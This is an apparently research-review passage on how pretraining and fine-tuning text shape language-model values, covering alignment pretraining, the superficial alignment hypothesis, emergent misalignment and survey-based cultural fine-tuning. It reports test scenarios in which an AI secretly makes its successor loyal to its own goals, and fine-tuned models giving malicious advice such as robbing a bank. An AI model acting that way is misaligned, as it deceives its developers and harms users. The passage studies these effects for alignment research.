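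Models trained on different corpora usually differ in other ways too, so comparing them rarely isolates the effect of the corpora. Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 was individualist and a Chinese model was collectivist, and attributed the difference to the models' training text. But the two models also had different developers and post-training. The researchers asked each model each question only once, and their description of the method doesn't make clear which Chinese model they used.

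*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained from scratch only on Polish text written before 1918. Given the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase of the period, the smaller model continued with an antisemitic stereotype of the time, the tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic analysis and invented the statistics. These are very few samples, though, and the prompt had already named the topic. When the larger model was given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, it wrote a birth notice.

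Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913 and measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower and lower probabilities to events after 1913, whereas a modern Llama model's probabilities changed little across the centuries. The training text clearly determines which events the model treats as likely, but this reflects the model's knowledge and is a poor guide to its values.

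### Changing only the text about AI

To show that pretraining text causes a model's values, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with text about how AI systems behave. They suspected that a model prompted to act as an AI assistant would behave like the AIs in its pretraining text, so articles and stories about treacherous machines could make it more treacherous.

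Researchers compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on another 50 billion. The first model received ordinary text. For the second, they filtered out documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which language models had written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. One model's synthetic documents show an AI behaving badly when it faces a high-stakes choice, and the other's show it behaving well, often after considering the bad option.

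The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions, one aligned (in keeping with what the AI's developers intend) and one misaligned. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had generated thousands of synthetic documents about scenarios similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503, which drew on textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

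| Pretraining text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the more important result, because the model could not have learned those answers from documents written for the same questions. This is still generalisation to fairly similar questions, since both groups concern AI safety and use the same format, and the same language model wrote them all.

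The effect was not proportional to the amount of text. The documents about badly behaved AIs raised misaligned choices by only six points on the matching questions and not at all on the others, perhaps because ordinary text already contains many examples of treacherous AIs. The number of documents is therefore at best a rough guide to how a model will behave.

All four models then went through identical post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers tested them again with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time.

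The two models had different pretraining text but the same fine-tuning, so comparing them comes close to the experiment that could separate selection from acquisition. If two million conversations had taught both models the value from scratch, the difference between them should have almost disappeared. But only about 150,000 of the conversations concerned safety, and these mostly dealt with misuse, such as requests for toxic content, rather than with deception or the pursuit of power. Examples aimed at the tested behaviour might have closed the gap. The interpretation is further complicated because, after post-training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

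Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the synthetic documents only during midtraining, roughly the last 10% of the base model's training. They also tried adding them in a short extra stage at the very end, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, this gave 15.2% misaligned choices, compared with 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout. General ability declined slightly, with the average score on seven standard tests falling by two to four percentage points.

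The only planned difference between the four models was their pretraining text about AI, so the experiment is much stronger evidence than any correlation that values depend on pretraining text. However, the researchers had the budget for only one training run per condition, and they tested small models with a simple choice between two written actions. Even so, a difference as large as 40% versus 6% is unlikely to be due to chance.

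The experiment falls short as a test of an underrepresented value. Ordinary text often praises honesty and condemns treachery, so the model only had to learn that AIs behave honestly too. The language models that wrote the documents could already describe good behaviour well enough to do so millions of times. No existing model could describe the farming community's norm that way without first learning it from the community's members.

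The members could hardly write the text themselves either. The full set of documents about well-behaved AIs came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or 275,000 per person for a group of twenty thousand. The late version used 500 million, which is still 25,000 per person.

The documents also differ in whom they describe. Tice and colleagues added text about AIs and then addressed the model as an AI. Documents about farmers describe other people, so a model could learn exactly what the farmers do without recommending it to anyone.

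### Whether post-training is the real source

Nearly all the models on the cultural map had gone through post-training, so their answers might reflect that stage rather than the corpus. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) argues that instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers) is the more plausible source of those answers, because the web is too large and varied for developers to have manipulated pretraining data substantially. But a corpus can be lopsided without manipulation. GPT-3's, for example, was 93% English.

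Better evidence supports the objection. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes the values a finished model expresses. Luo and colleagues built the example answers for their 1913 model entirely from old documents to avoid introducing modern attitudes. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual autonomy over the group, and did this for both sides of six disagreements. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even where they had initially leaned the other way.

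Post-training can overturn a default from pretraining. With further training, the models of Dierking and colleagues also became worse at answering from the opposite side when asked. A failed persona prompt therefore does not prove that the pretraining corpus lacked the value, because later training may have made the value harder to bring out.

Base models seem to have a political leaning before post-training begins. Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model leaned the same way on policy issues as its post-trained versions, but more weakly. The fine-tuning data leaned further left than the main pretraining corpus, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 in the corpus.

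*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models and found separate internal patterns for all five kinds of moral concern it tested. Post-training strengthened or weakened these patterns but did not create them. This is limited evidence that pretraining sets a model's values, since a model can distinguish talk of loyalty from talk of fairness without favouring either. The most direct answer to the objection is still the gap between 34% and 9% that Tice and colleagues found after identical post-training.

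The two stages can also be combined in a formula. One common kind of post-training rewards good answers while penalising departures from the base model. Dierking and colleagues give the ideal result as

π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π<sub>base</sub>(*y*|*x*) · exp(β *r*(*x*,*y*)),

where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and a larger β means a looser tie to the base model. Suppose the base model gives repaying the cousin a probability of 0.9 and helping another family 0.1. For the two answers to draw level, the difference in their rewards, multiplied by β, has to reach ln 9, or about 2.2. If the base model gives the community's answer a probability of only one in a million, the figure is about 13.8. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the reward.

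This helps explain why Dierking and colleagues could reverse the defaults so quickly. Each question included both answers, and before fine-tuning, the models could already follow either side when asked. The fine-tuning only had to select between values the models already represented.

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers has no built-in penalty for diverging from the base model. In principle, it can raise the probability of any answer to nearly 1 for questions in the dataset, however rare that answer was in the pretraining text. The starting values from pretraining still matter for questions outside the dataset, such as the one about the hospital bill.

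## Why a few examples can change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on answers about seed and livestock also affects its advice about a hospital bill, but it is less obvious why it should have the effect the farming community wants. On the selection account, the examples bring out a pattern of judgements the model already has.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposes an influential version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, the training that makes it a helpful assistant) only teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with users. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

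"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without preference optimisation. About 750 examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The questions covered many subjects, but the answers shared one style. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models from early 2023. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. It did better against a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

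Variety and quality mattered more than quantity. In smaller tests with 2,000 examples each, varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than uniform how-to questions from wikiHow, and filtering out poor answers raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples of the same kind hardly helped. Adding just 30 written conversations made the model much better at holding a conversation, which fits the hypothesis well, since pretraining text contains a lot of dialogue.

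The evidence on values is weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples refused a harmful request. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it failed more often when that intent was implicit. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller LLaMA 2 model on the same data, and a measure of harmful answers rose from 0.66 to 0.84. The examples apparently taught helpfulness better than refusal.

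Chen and colleagues also measured how much of alignment is superficial. They trained only the last layer of a base model, which converts the model's internal state into word probabilities, to imitate a fully aligned model. This eliminated toxic and unsafe answers in their tests, but recovered on average only 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The two models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where a refusal usually begins. Advice about the hospital bill is probably more like the maths problems, because the model has to keep track of who gave what to whom.

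Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that chat answers are a poor test of what a model has learned. They fine-tuned base models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Performance *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as

*P* ∝ *D*<sup>1/*b*</sup>,

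where *b* is a constant for each model and task. Improvements in format levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. This doesn't establish that the models gained new abilities, because they may have learned to apply old ones more reliably. It does count against the claim that a few examples are enough for any task.

One of their comparisons also shows how judging answers by preference can mislead. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples solved 14.7% of school maths problems, while one fine-tuned on 1,000 maths examples solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time. A fluent answer about the cousin could similarly mislead a reader who did not already know the norm.

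### How much information a model needs

Words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague enough for both sides of this dispute to be right. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore restated the hypothesis in terms of information. For a task *T* and a target score δ, they define the complexity

*C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | θ)

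as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use a model with parameters θ. The program can contain training examples, extra parameters or a prompt, so the definition puts all three on one scale. The information that the model holds about the task is

*I*(*T*<sub>δ</sub>; θ) = *C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub>) − *C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | θ),

where *C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub>) is the length of the shortest program without the model. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many tasks require a long program without a pretrained model and only a short one with it.

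Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, which gives an upper limit on its length. In tests with maths, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. The 80 PALMS examples are a similar size, about 120 kilobytes. However, base models usually needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, while post-trained models needed programs several orders of magnitude shorter. If values behave like these tasks, a community might get further with a small dataset by starting from a post-trained model than from a base model.

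A short program is compatible with the model acquiring a new value as well as selecting one it already had. For example, "Help a third household and never repay the giver" is about fifty characters long. If a model could apply this norm correctly after reading the sentence in its prompt, the program would be tiny, even if the norm had never appeared in its pretraining text. The model would only have needed to know what households, gifts and repayment are.

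### A formula for selection

Selection in its pure form follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is a weighted mixture of patterns, each of which assigns a probability to every possible answer. Let *A* be the community's norm and *B* a more common pattern, and let *r* be the probability that *A* gives to a training example divided by the probability that *B* gives to it. Each example multiplies the odds of *A* over *B* by *r*, so after *n* similar examples

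odds of *A* over *B* = prior odds × *r*<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the prior odds are 1 to *K*, the two patterns become equally likely after ln *K* / ln *r* examples. The table gives this number, rounded up, for some values of *r* that were invented for illustration, not measured from any model.

| How much better *A* predicts each example | Prior odds of 1 to 100 | Prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
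| *r* = 2 | 7 examples | 20 examples |
| *r* = 1.2 | 26 examples | 76 examples |
| *r* = 1.05 | 95 examples | 284 examples |
| *r* = 1 | never | never |

Overcoming rarity by itself takes few extra examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the rarity. At *r* = 2, a norm that is ten thousand times rarer needs only 13 more examples. Selection alone therefore doesn't imply that small datasets must fail for values with little pretraining text, which is the pessimistic reading of the PALMS experiment.

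A common value that fits the same examples is a much greater obstacle. At *r* = 1.05, a dataset of 80 examples can overcome prior odds no worse than about 1 to 50. For the farming community, the hardest rival to rule out is probably "paying it forward", which encourages people to help others but also lets them repay the giver. The answer "When the next family runs short of seed, give them some of yours" is about equally likely under both patterns, so *r* is close to 1, and even a thousand such answers would change little. The answer "Do not take seed back to your neighbour, because that would end the tie between you" is much less likely under the rival pattern. A few dozen answers of this second kind could have more effect than a thousand of the first kind.

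Another rival to the general rule is the same rule restricted to farming. If all hundred answers are about seed, livestock and harvest labour, the restricted rule predicts them at least as well as a rule for every kind of help. The examples then give no reason to prefer the general rule, and the model's response to the hospital bill depends on the prior odds. A handful of answers about illness, money and childcare would count heavily against the restricted rule. This may partly explain why varied questions worked better in LIMA, although that experiment measured helpfulness rather than values.

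A pattern with no weight is never selected, because zero times any number is zero. If the mixture contains nothing like the prohibition on repayment, the examples can only favour the closest pattern it does contain. The formula could not explain a model that learned the prohibition anyway.

### Where training departs from the formula

The best test of the formula used examples in a prompt rather than fine-tuning. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they would say things such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." Before each question, they inserted up to 128 examples of how a particular character, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, would answer. As the number of examples grew, models took on the character slowly, then suddenly, then levelled off, as the formula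 predicts. Doubling odds of 1 to 1,000 barely changes the probability, but four doublings near the turning point raise it from 20% to 80%.

The researchers' fitted model predicted a Llama model's answers on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. But the log odds grew with *n*<sup>1−α</sup> rather than *n*, so each further example shifted them less than the one before. If α were 0.5, evidence that would otherwise take 20 examples would take 400. The researchers deliberately chose characters that the models could imitate well but rarely did by default. The results are therefore strong evidence that selection works for patterns a model already has, but they don't show whether it works for patterns the model lacks.

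Fine-tuning differs from Bayes' rule in more basic ways. Training on the same answer a second time changes the parameters again, even though the repeat provides no new evidence. PALMS went through its examples twice and LIMA up to fifteen times, so a fine-tuned model can become much more certain than the examples justify. The formula also has no learning rate, and it assumes that each example adds independent evidence, which fifty nearly identical answers about seed would not.

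*R²A* (2026) distinguishes how a model settles on a persona from how well it then acts as that persona would. A model could settle on the community's way of thinking and still reason badly about a difficult case.

Fine-tuning can also damage the patterns themselves. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models from four families answer 30 moral questions in the roles of 100 people, ten times each, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on either insecure or secure code. The share of GPT-4o's ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Across the four families, a measure of how consistently a model gave the same answer in the same role fell by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code. Since harmless training was enough to cause most of this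 loss, a community that fine-tunes a model on its own values may also make it worse at representing other people's.

### Narrow training that spreads

A writer who gives reckless advice about money probably gives reckless advice about medicine too, and a model that predicts text well has to learn such connections. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed the persona selection model in 2026. As *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) summarises it, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, and post-training then selects and refines an assistant from them.

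*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) points out that the personas do not start with equal weight. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds that an assistant made up of fragments of many speakers inherits the values in those fragments. Farmers would contribute very few of the fragments.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and the model began to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it appeared in 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to have learned more from what the code implied about its writer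 than from the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions per field, with correct and incorrect answers, and trained separate models on each kind of answer. Only the incorrect answers made models broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

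To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They trained it on the model's activity as it processed pretraining text, then looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Costa and Vicente note that this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining data. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on bad advice about cars brought out something the model had already learned.

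Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples then suppressed the misalignment completely, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment. In the formula, the helpful assistant had a high weight to begin with, so it was easy to restore. A community's rare norm would start with a low weight and could be easy to lose. If the community teaches it with a hundred answers and someone later fine-tunes the model on a few hundred ordinary ones, the model may go back to giving the usual advice about repaying the cousin.

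Nadaf tested more directly whether the spread depends on something that exists before fine-tuning. He had an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters process the same text twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. The text was identical, so the differences in the model's internal activity came only from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated fields, these differences lay mostly along the same few directions, which together form a persona subspace.

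He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, after which 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When he removed the persona subspace from the model's internal activity throughout training, the figure fell to 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when he removed a random subspace of the same size. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

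The removal result is not conclusive, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning from the fine-tuning data at all. Adding the subspace avoids this problem and gives better evidence for selection. However, Nadaf extracted the subspace from a post-trained model, so it may have formed in post-training rather than pretraining. He also reports that removing it only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so the rest may depend on other changes.

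He measured only one model, though he cites work by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same kind of removal reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. These experiments show that a narrow set of examples can bring out a broad pattern, but they all concern villainy, which is very common in fiction, rather than a value that is rare in pretraining text.

### Predicting how far a value will spread

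Before paying for training, a community would like to know whether the model will apply its norm to the hospital bill. The context in which the training examples appear is a useful clue. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models to show one of four behaviours, such as flattery or mentioning goblins in every answer. They used 15 different system prompts in training and checked whether the behaviour also appeared under prompts a model had not been trained with.

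Before training, researchers measured how much each system prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its default state. The larger the shift, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to the prompt used in training, with a correlation of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model. In a follow-up experiment, they first trained the model to respond under a "playful" prompt much as it did by default. When the model then learned flattery under this prompt, the flattery spread much more widely, which suggests that the size of the shift affects how far a behaviour spreads.

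If norms behave similarly, the community should not begin every example with an instruction to answer as one of its members, because the model might then apply the norm only when it receives that instruction. Examples in the assistant's ordinary setting would be more likely to change its default advice. However, these experiments measured whether behaviour spread between prompts, not between topics such as seed and hospital bills.

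Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, did study spread between topics. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers about one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared in others. For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed approximately

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>new</sub>) = α + β Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>trained</sub>),

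where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate into units of a normal distribution, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become roughly −1, 0 and 1. The slope β indicates how strongly the behaviour carries over. Suppose training raises the rate on the trained subject from 50% to 84%, and the rate on a new subject starts at 16%. With a slope of 0.63, the new rate would rise to about 36%, and with a slope of 0.37, to about 26%.

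The researchers trained a model on medical advice and tested it on do-it-yourself questions. They measured a slope of 0.63 when they updated only the model's first three layers, and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the regularisation usually made little difference to the slope. The researchers wanted to contain unsafe behaviour, so they recommend updating the later layers. A community that wants its norm to spread might need to update the earlier layers instead.

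Predictions of a left-out model's results, made from the other models' results, explained a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery. But the prediction requires the rate on the trained subject, which is only available after fine-tuning. It also requires earlier measurements for the same pair of subjects, which no community would have for a norm that nobody has tried to teach.

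Predictions for individual questions made before training were much less accurate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded how Qwen models internally represented more than 1,700 questions before fine-tuning the models on narrow, mostly harmful data. These representations explained between 20% and 50% of the variance in how well aligned the fine-tuned models' answers were. The pretrained model's answers were a weaker guide, and their correlation with the fine-tuned models' answers averaged about 0.3. So fine-tuning did not simply return the models to their pretrained behaviour. Asking a base model about the hospital bill may therefore give only a rough idea of what a fine-tuned model will say.

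### How quickly stances change

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's positions on political and moral questions even when nobody intends this. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on two widely used sets of example conversations and checked their stances throughout training. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, the probability that a small Llama model took a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. The probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training.

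The same model behaved differently after training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers. Its neutrality on immigration hardly changed, while its support rose by 0.15. These results match the content of the datasets. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, and 67% in Alpaca supported the position in question. Both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

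We would expect such rapid change if fine-tuning selects a stance the model can already express. However, the datasets contain many answers on these same topics, so the models could also have learned the stances directly. We also can't tell from this experiment what a very small dataset can do, because Bhatia and colleagues saved the WildChat models only every 500 training steps. By the first save, each model had processed far more examples than PALMS contained.

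Preference optimisation usually changed the stances less. With a common preference dataset, support for immigration rose by 0.02 to 0.18, depending on the algorithm. The researchers call such changes minimal, although one algorithm raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, not much less than WildChat's effect on support for immigration. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style and rarely in values. This means *r* in the formula was close to 1.

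They then took 9,453 prompts from existing preference datasets and had a language model write two new answers to each, one for a position and one against it. With this clearer contrast, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, strongly reinforced a stance the model already favoured. When the model rarely took the preferred stance, DPO moved it only part of the way there. Another algorithm, PPO, changed almost nothing at its usual setting, because it penalises departures from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. A community with a rare norm should therefore teach it with example answers first. If it also collects preferences, the rejected answers should express the common norm, such as repaying the cousin, and not just be badly written.

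### What would count as acquisition

Success on new questions is evidence of acquisition only if the model could not apply the norm before fine-tuning. Suppose it gives the wrong advice about the hospital bill when it knows only that the user belongs to the farming community. Researchers could then add a one-sentence statement of the rule to the prompt. If the model now answered correctly, it could already apply the rule but had not linked it to the community. Fine-tuning would only have to teach it that link, and a small dataset might be enough. But if the model misapplied the rule even after reading it, for example by recommending a small gift in return, fine-tuning would have to teach it a way of reasoning. The number of examples would then probably matter as much as it did for maths in the experiments of Raghavendra and colleagues.

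Those researchers also provide the best evidence that fine-tuning can add something missing from pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when their Llama 3 model's pretraining data ended. One was that Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They fine-tuned models on questions and answers about the events, then asked questions that required a further step, such as who the singer's father is. A model first trained to reason in steps learned the new facts and used them better than the base model.

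These events happened after the pretraining data ended, so the model should not have learned about them from that data. However, the model trained to reason answered 32% of the direct questions correctly before it had learned any of the events, so some answers must have been easy to guess, or the cutoff was not as strict as the researchers assumed. Still, fine-tuning added new information, and the model combined it with a fact it had already learned, the name of a singer's father. A model would have to combine new and existing information in a similar way to apply a newly learned prohibition to a hospital bill.

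In the goblin experiment by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, models learned to mention goblins in answer to every question. Hardly anybody writes that way, so the models can't have had many examples to imitate in pretraining. When the training prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. The models seem to have learned a simple rule made from familiar parts. But following that rule takes very little judgement, and a capable model can do it on request.

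There is evidence from experiments that fine-tuning can teach new facts and new verbal habits, and that skills improve with more examples, but none of these experiments taught a model a moral judgement that was missing from its pretraining text. An invented norm would be best for testing this, because researchers could be sure that no corpus contains it and could write a version that differs from a common norm in just one respect. They could then vary the number of examples and see whether a model trained only on answers about seed also applies the norm to illness.

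## Fine-tuning on survey answers and what carries over

Researchers who want to give a model a real group's values usually start from a survey, because the answers already exist and come from members of the group. They can also hold back some answers for testing. CultureLLM (2024) fine-tuned models on answers from the World Values Survey and reworded versions of them. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the earliest popular frameworks of this kind.

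### From a survey row to a training pair

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used World Values Survey answers from 2,012 people in Singapore, along with each person's sex, age, ethnicity and religion. In one question, people rated from 1 to 10 how essential it is to democracy that governments tax the rich and subsidise the poor. The most common answer was 10 among the 169 men aged 65 or over, and 5 among men aged 25 to 34.

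The researchers turned each of these results into a training pair. For the older men, the prompt tells the model to respond as a typical Singaporean man aged 65 or over, then gives the question and its options and asks for only a number. The target response is "Answer: 10". For the younger men, only the persona and the number change. After fine-tuning, researchers test the model on personas or questions left out of training.

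Pairs like this are easy to produce, but they contain much less than the farming community's written answers. They include no reason for the 10 and no example of what follows from it, and they reduce 169 people to one number. To keep that number reliable, Tan and colleagues dropped every subgroup with fewer than 30 respondents, including Singapore's Eurasians, who had only ten. A national survey would have interviewed about five people from the farming community, so that group would have been dropped too.

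### New subgroups in Singapore

The dataset contains 20,877 pairs covering 214 questions and 98 subgroups. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned seven open-weight models of up to about eight billion parameters on 50 of the subgroups, such as Malays, Muslims and women aged 25 to 34. They tested the models on the other 48, which combine age with religion, age with ethnicity, or ethnicity with religion.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored highest, predicting a subgroup's most common answer 57.4% of the time. The seven smaller models averaged 45.0% before fine-tuning and 62.4% after. The paper gives the improvement as 17.4%, but it is 17.4 percentage points, or nearly 39% of the starting score. The gains varied widely. Sailor2, a model built for Southeast Asia, rose from 35.6% to 72.0%, while Phi-4-mini rose only from 42.7% to 45.6%.

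The test subgroups were only partly new. All 214 questions also appeared in training, and for 49 of them every subgroup had the same most common answer. Some of the test subgroups also consist of nearly the same people as the training subgroups. Of the 236 Malays in the survey, 227 are Muslim, so a model trained on Malays' answers has in effect already learned those of Malay Muslims. The gain was still 16.4 points for combinations of age and religion, which overlap much less with the training subgroups, so overlap doesn't fully explain the results. But a model could also have done well by learning each question's usual answer in Singapore and making little use of the persona.

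Far less carried over when the models answered in their own words. Another language model compared each answer with one from GPT-4.1 and judged which was closer to the subgroup's position. Fine-tuning raised the seven models' win rate by only 2.2 percentage points on average, and several of the changes were not statistically significant. This result matters more than the 17.4 points for a community that wants good advice about hospital bills.

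Before fine-tuning, the models already fitted some Singaporeans better than others. They averaged 48.9% for Chinese people aged 16 to 24 but 38.1% for Malays aged 35 to 44, and 50.7% for Protestants but 43.4% for Buddhists. Tan and colleagues also report that the models fitted men better than women, by only 0.3 points overall but by about four points among people aged 25 to 34.

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap in accuracy between subgroups. On average, the worst-served subgroup went from 24% below the best-served one to 18% below. On a measure that also counts how far off a wrong answer is, the relative gap widened from 28% of the largest error to 34%. The average error still fell for every subgroup, and the absolute difference between the largest and smallest average errors shrank slightly, but the worst-served subgroups improved by a smaller proportion than the others.

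Singapore is a well-documented country, and Tan and colleagues cannot rule out that the survey's data appeared in the models' pretraining text. Their study is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning can bring out the views of known groups, but we can't learn much from it about a group that hardly appears in that text.

### New questions and new countries

The Singapore test did not include any new questions like the one about the hospital bill. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on 150 questions from the World Values Survey, with answers from 46 countries. They then tested the models on other countries, including eight in Africa, and on a later block of questions, mostly about politics.

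Instead of a single most common answer, each model learned to reproduce the share of people who chose each option. Training minimised

Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *P*<sub>human</sub>(*o*) · log( *P*<sub>human</sub>(*o*) / *P*<sub>model</sub>(*o*) ),

where *P*<sub>human</sub>(*o*) is the share of a country's respondents who chose option *o*, and *P*<sub>model</sub>(*o*) is the probability that the model gives to it. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical. In Andorra, for example, 15% of respondents were very interested in politics and 28% were not at all interested, and a model would have to match both figures.

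The table shows how similar the predicted and real distributions were for a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. A score of 1 means they were identical. For the last column, the researchers put a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After | After, wrong country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| African countries, trained questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
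| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |

Predicting answers was easier for new countries than for new questions, which reverses the earlier rule of thumb that a new group is harder than a new topic. This is probably because people in different countries often answer the same question similarly, so training on a question in some countries gives a model much of what it needs to predict the answers in a new one.

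The last column supports this explanation. Over all the tests, about four-fifths of this model's improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Across the seven models, the share ranged from about half to nine-tenths. The models had mostly learned how people in general answer such questions. They also learned something about particular countries, because naming the right one made more difference after fine-tuning than before. On average, its effect on the similarity score rose from about 0.005 to 0.026. (The paper's text describes this effect as a 16.7% drop, which does not match its results table.)

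Some of the improvement carried over to another survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. For countries outside the training set, the Llama model picked the majority's answer 56.8% of the time after fine-tuning, up from 44.6% before. Cao and colleagues stress that their models can only predict survey answers, and that the study doesn't show whether this training would make a general-purpose assistant less biased.

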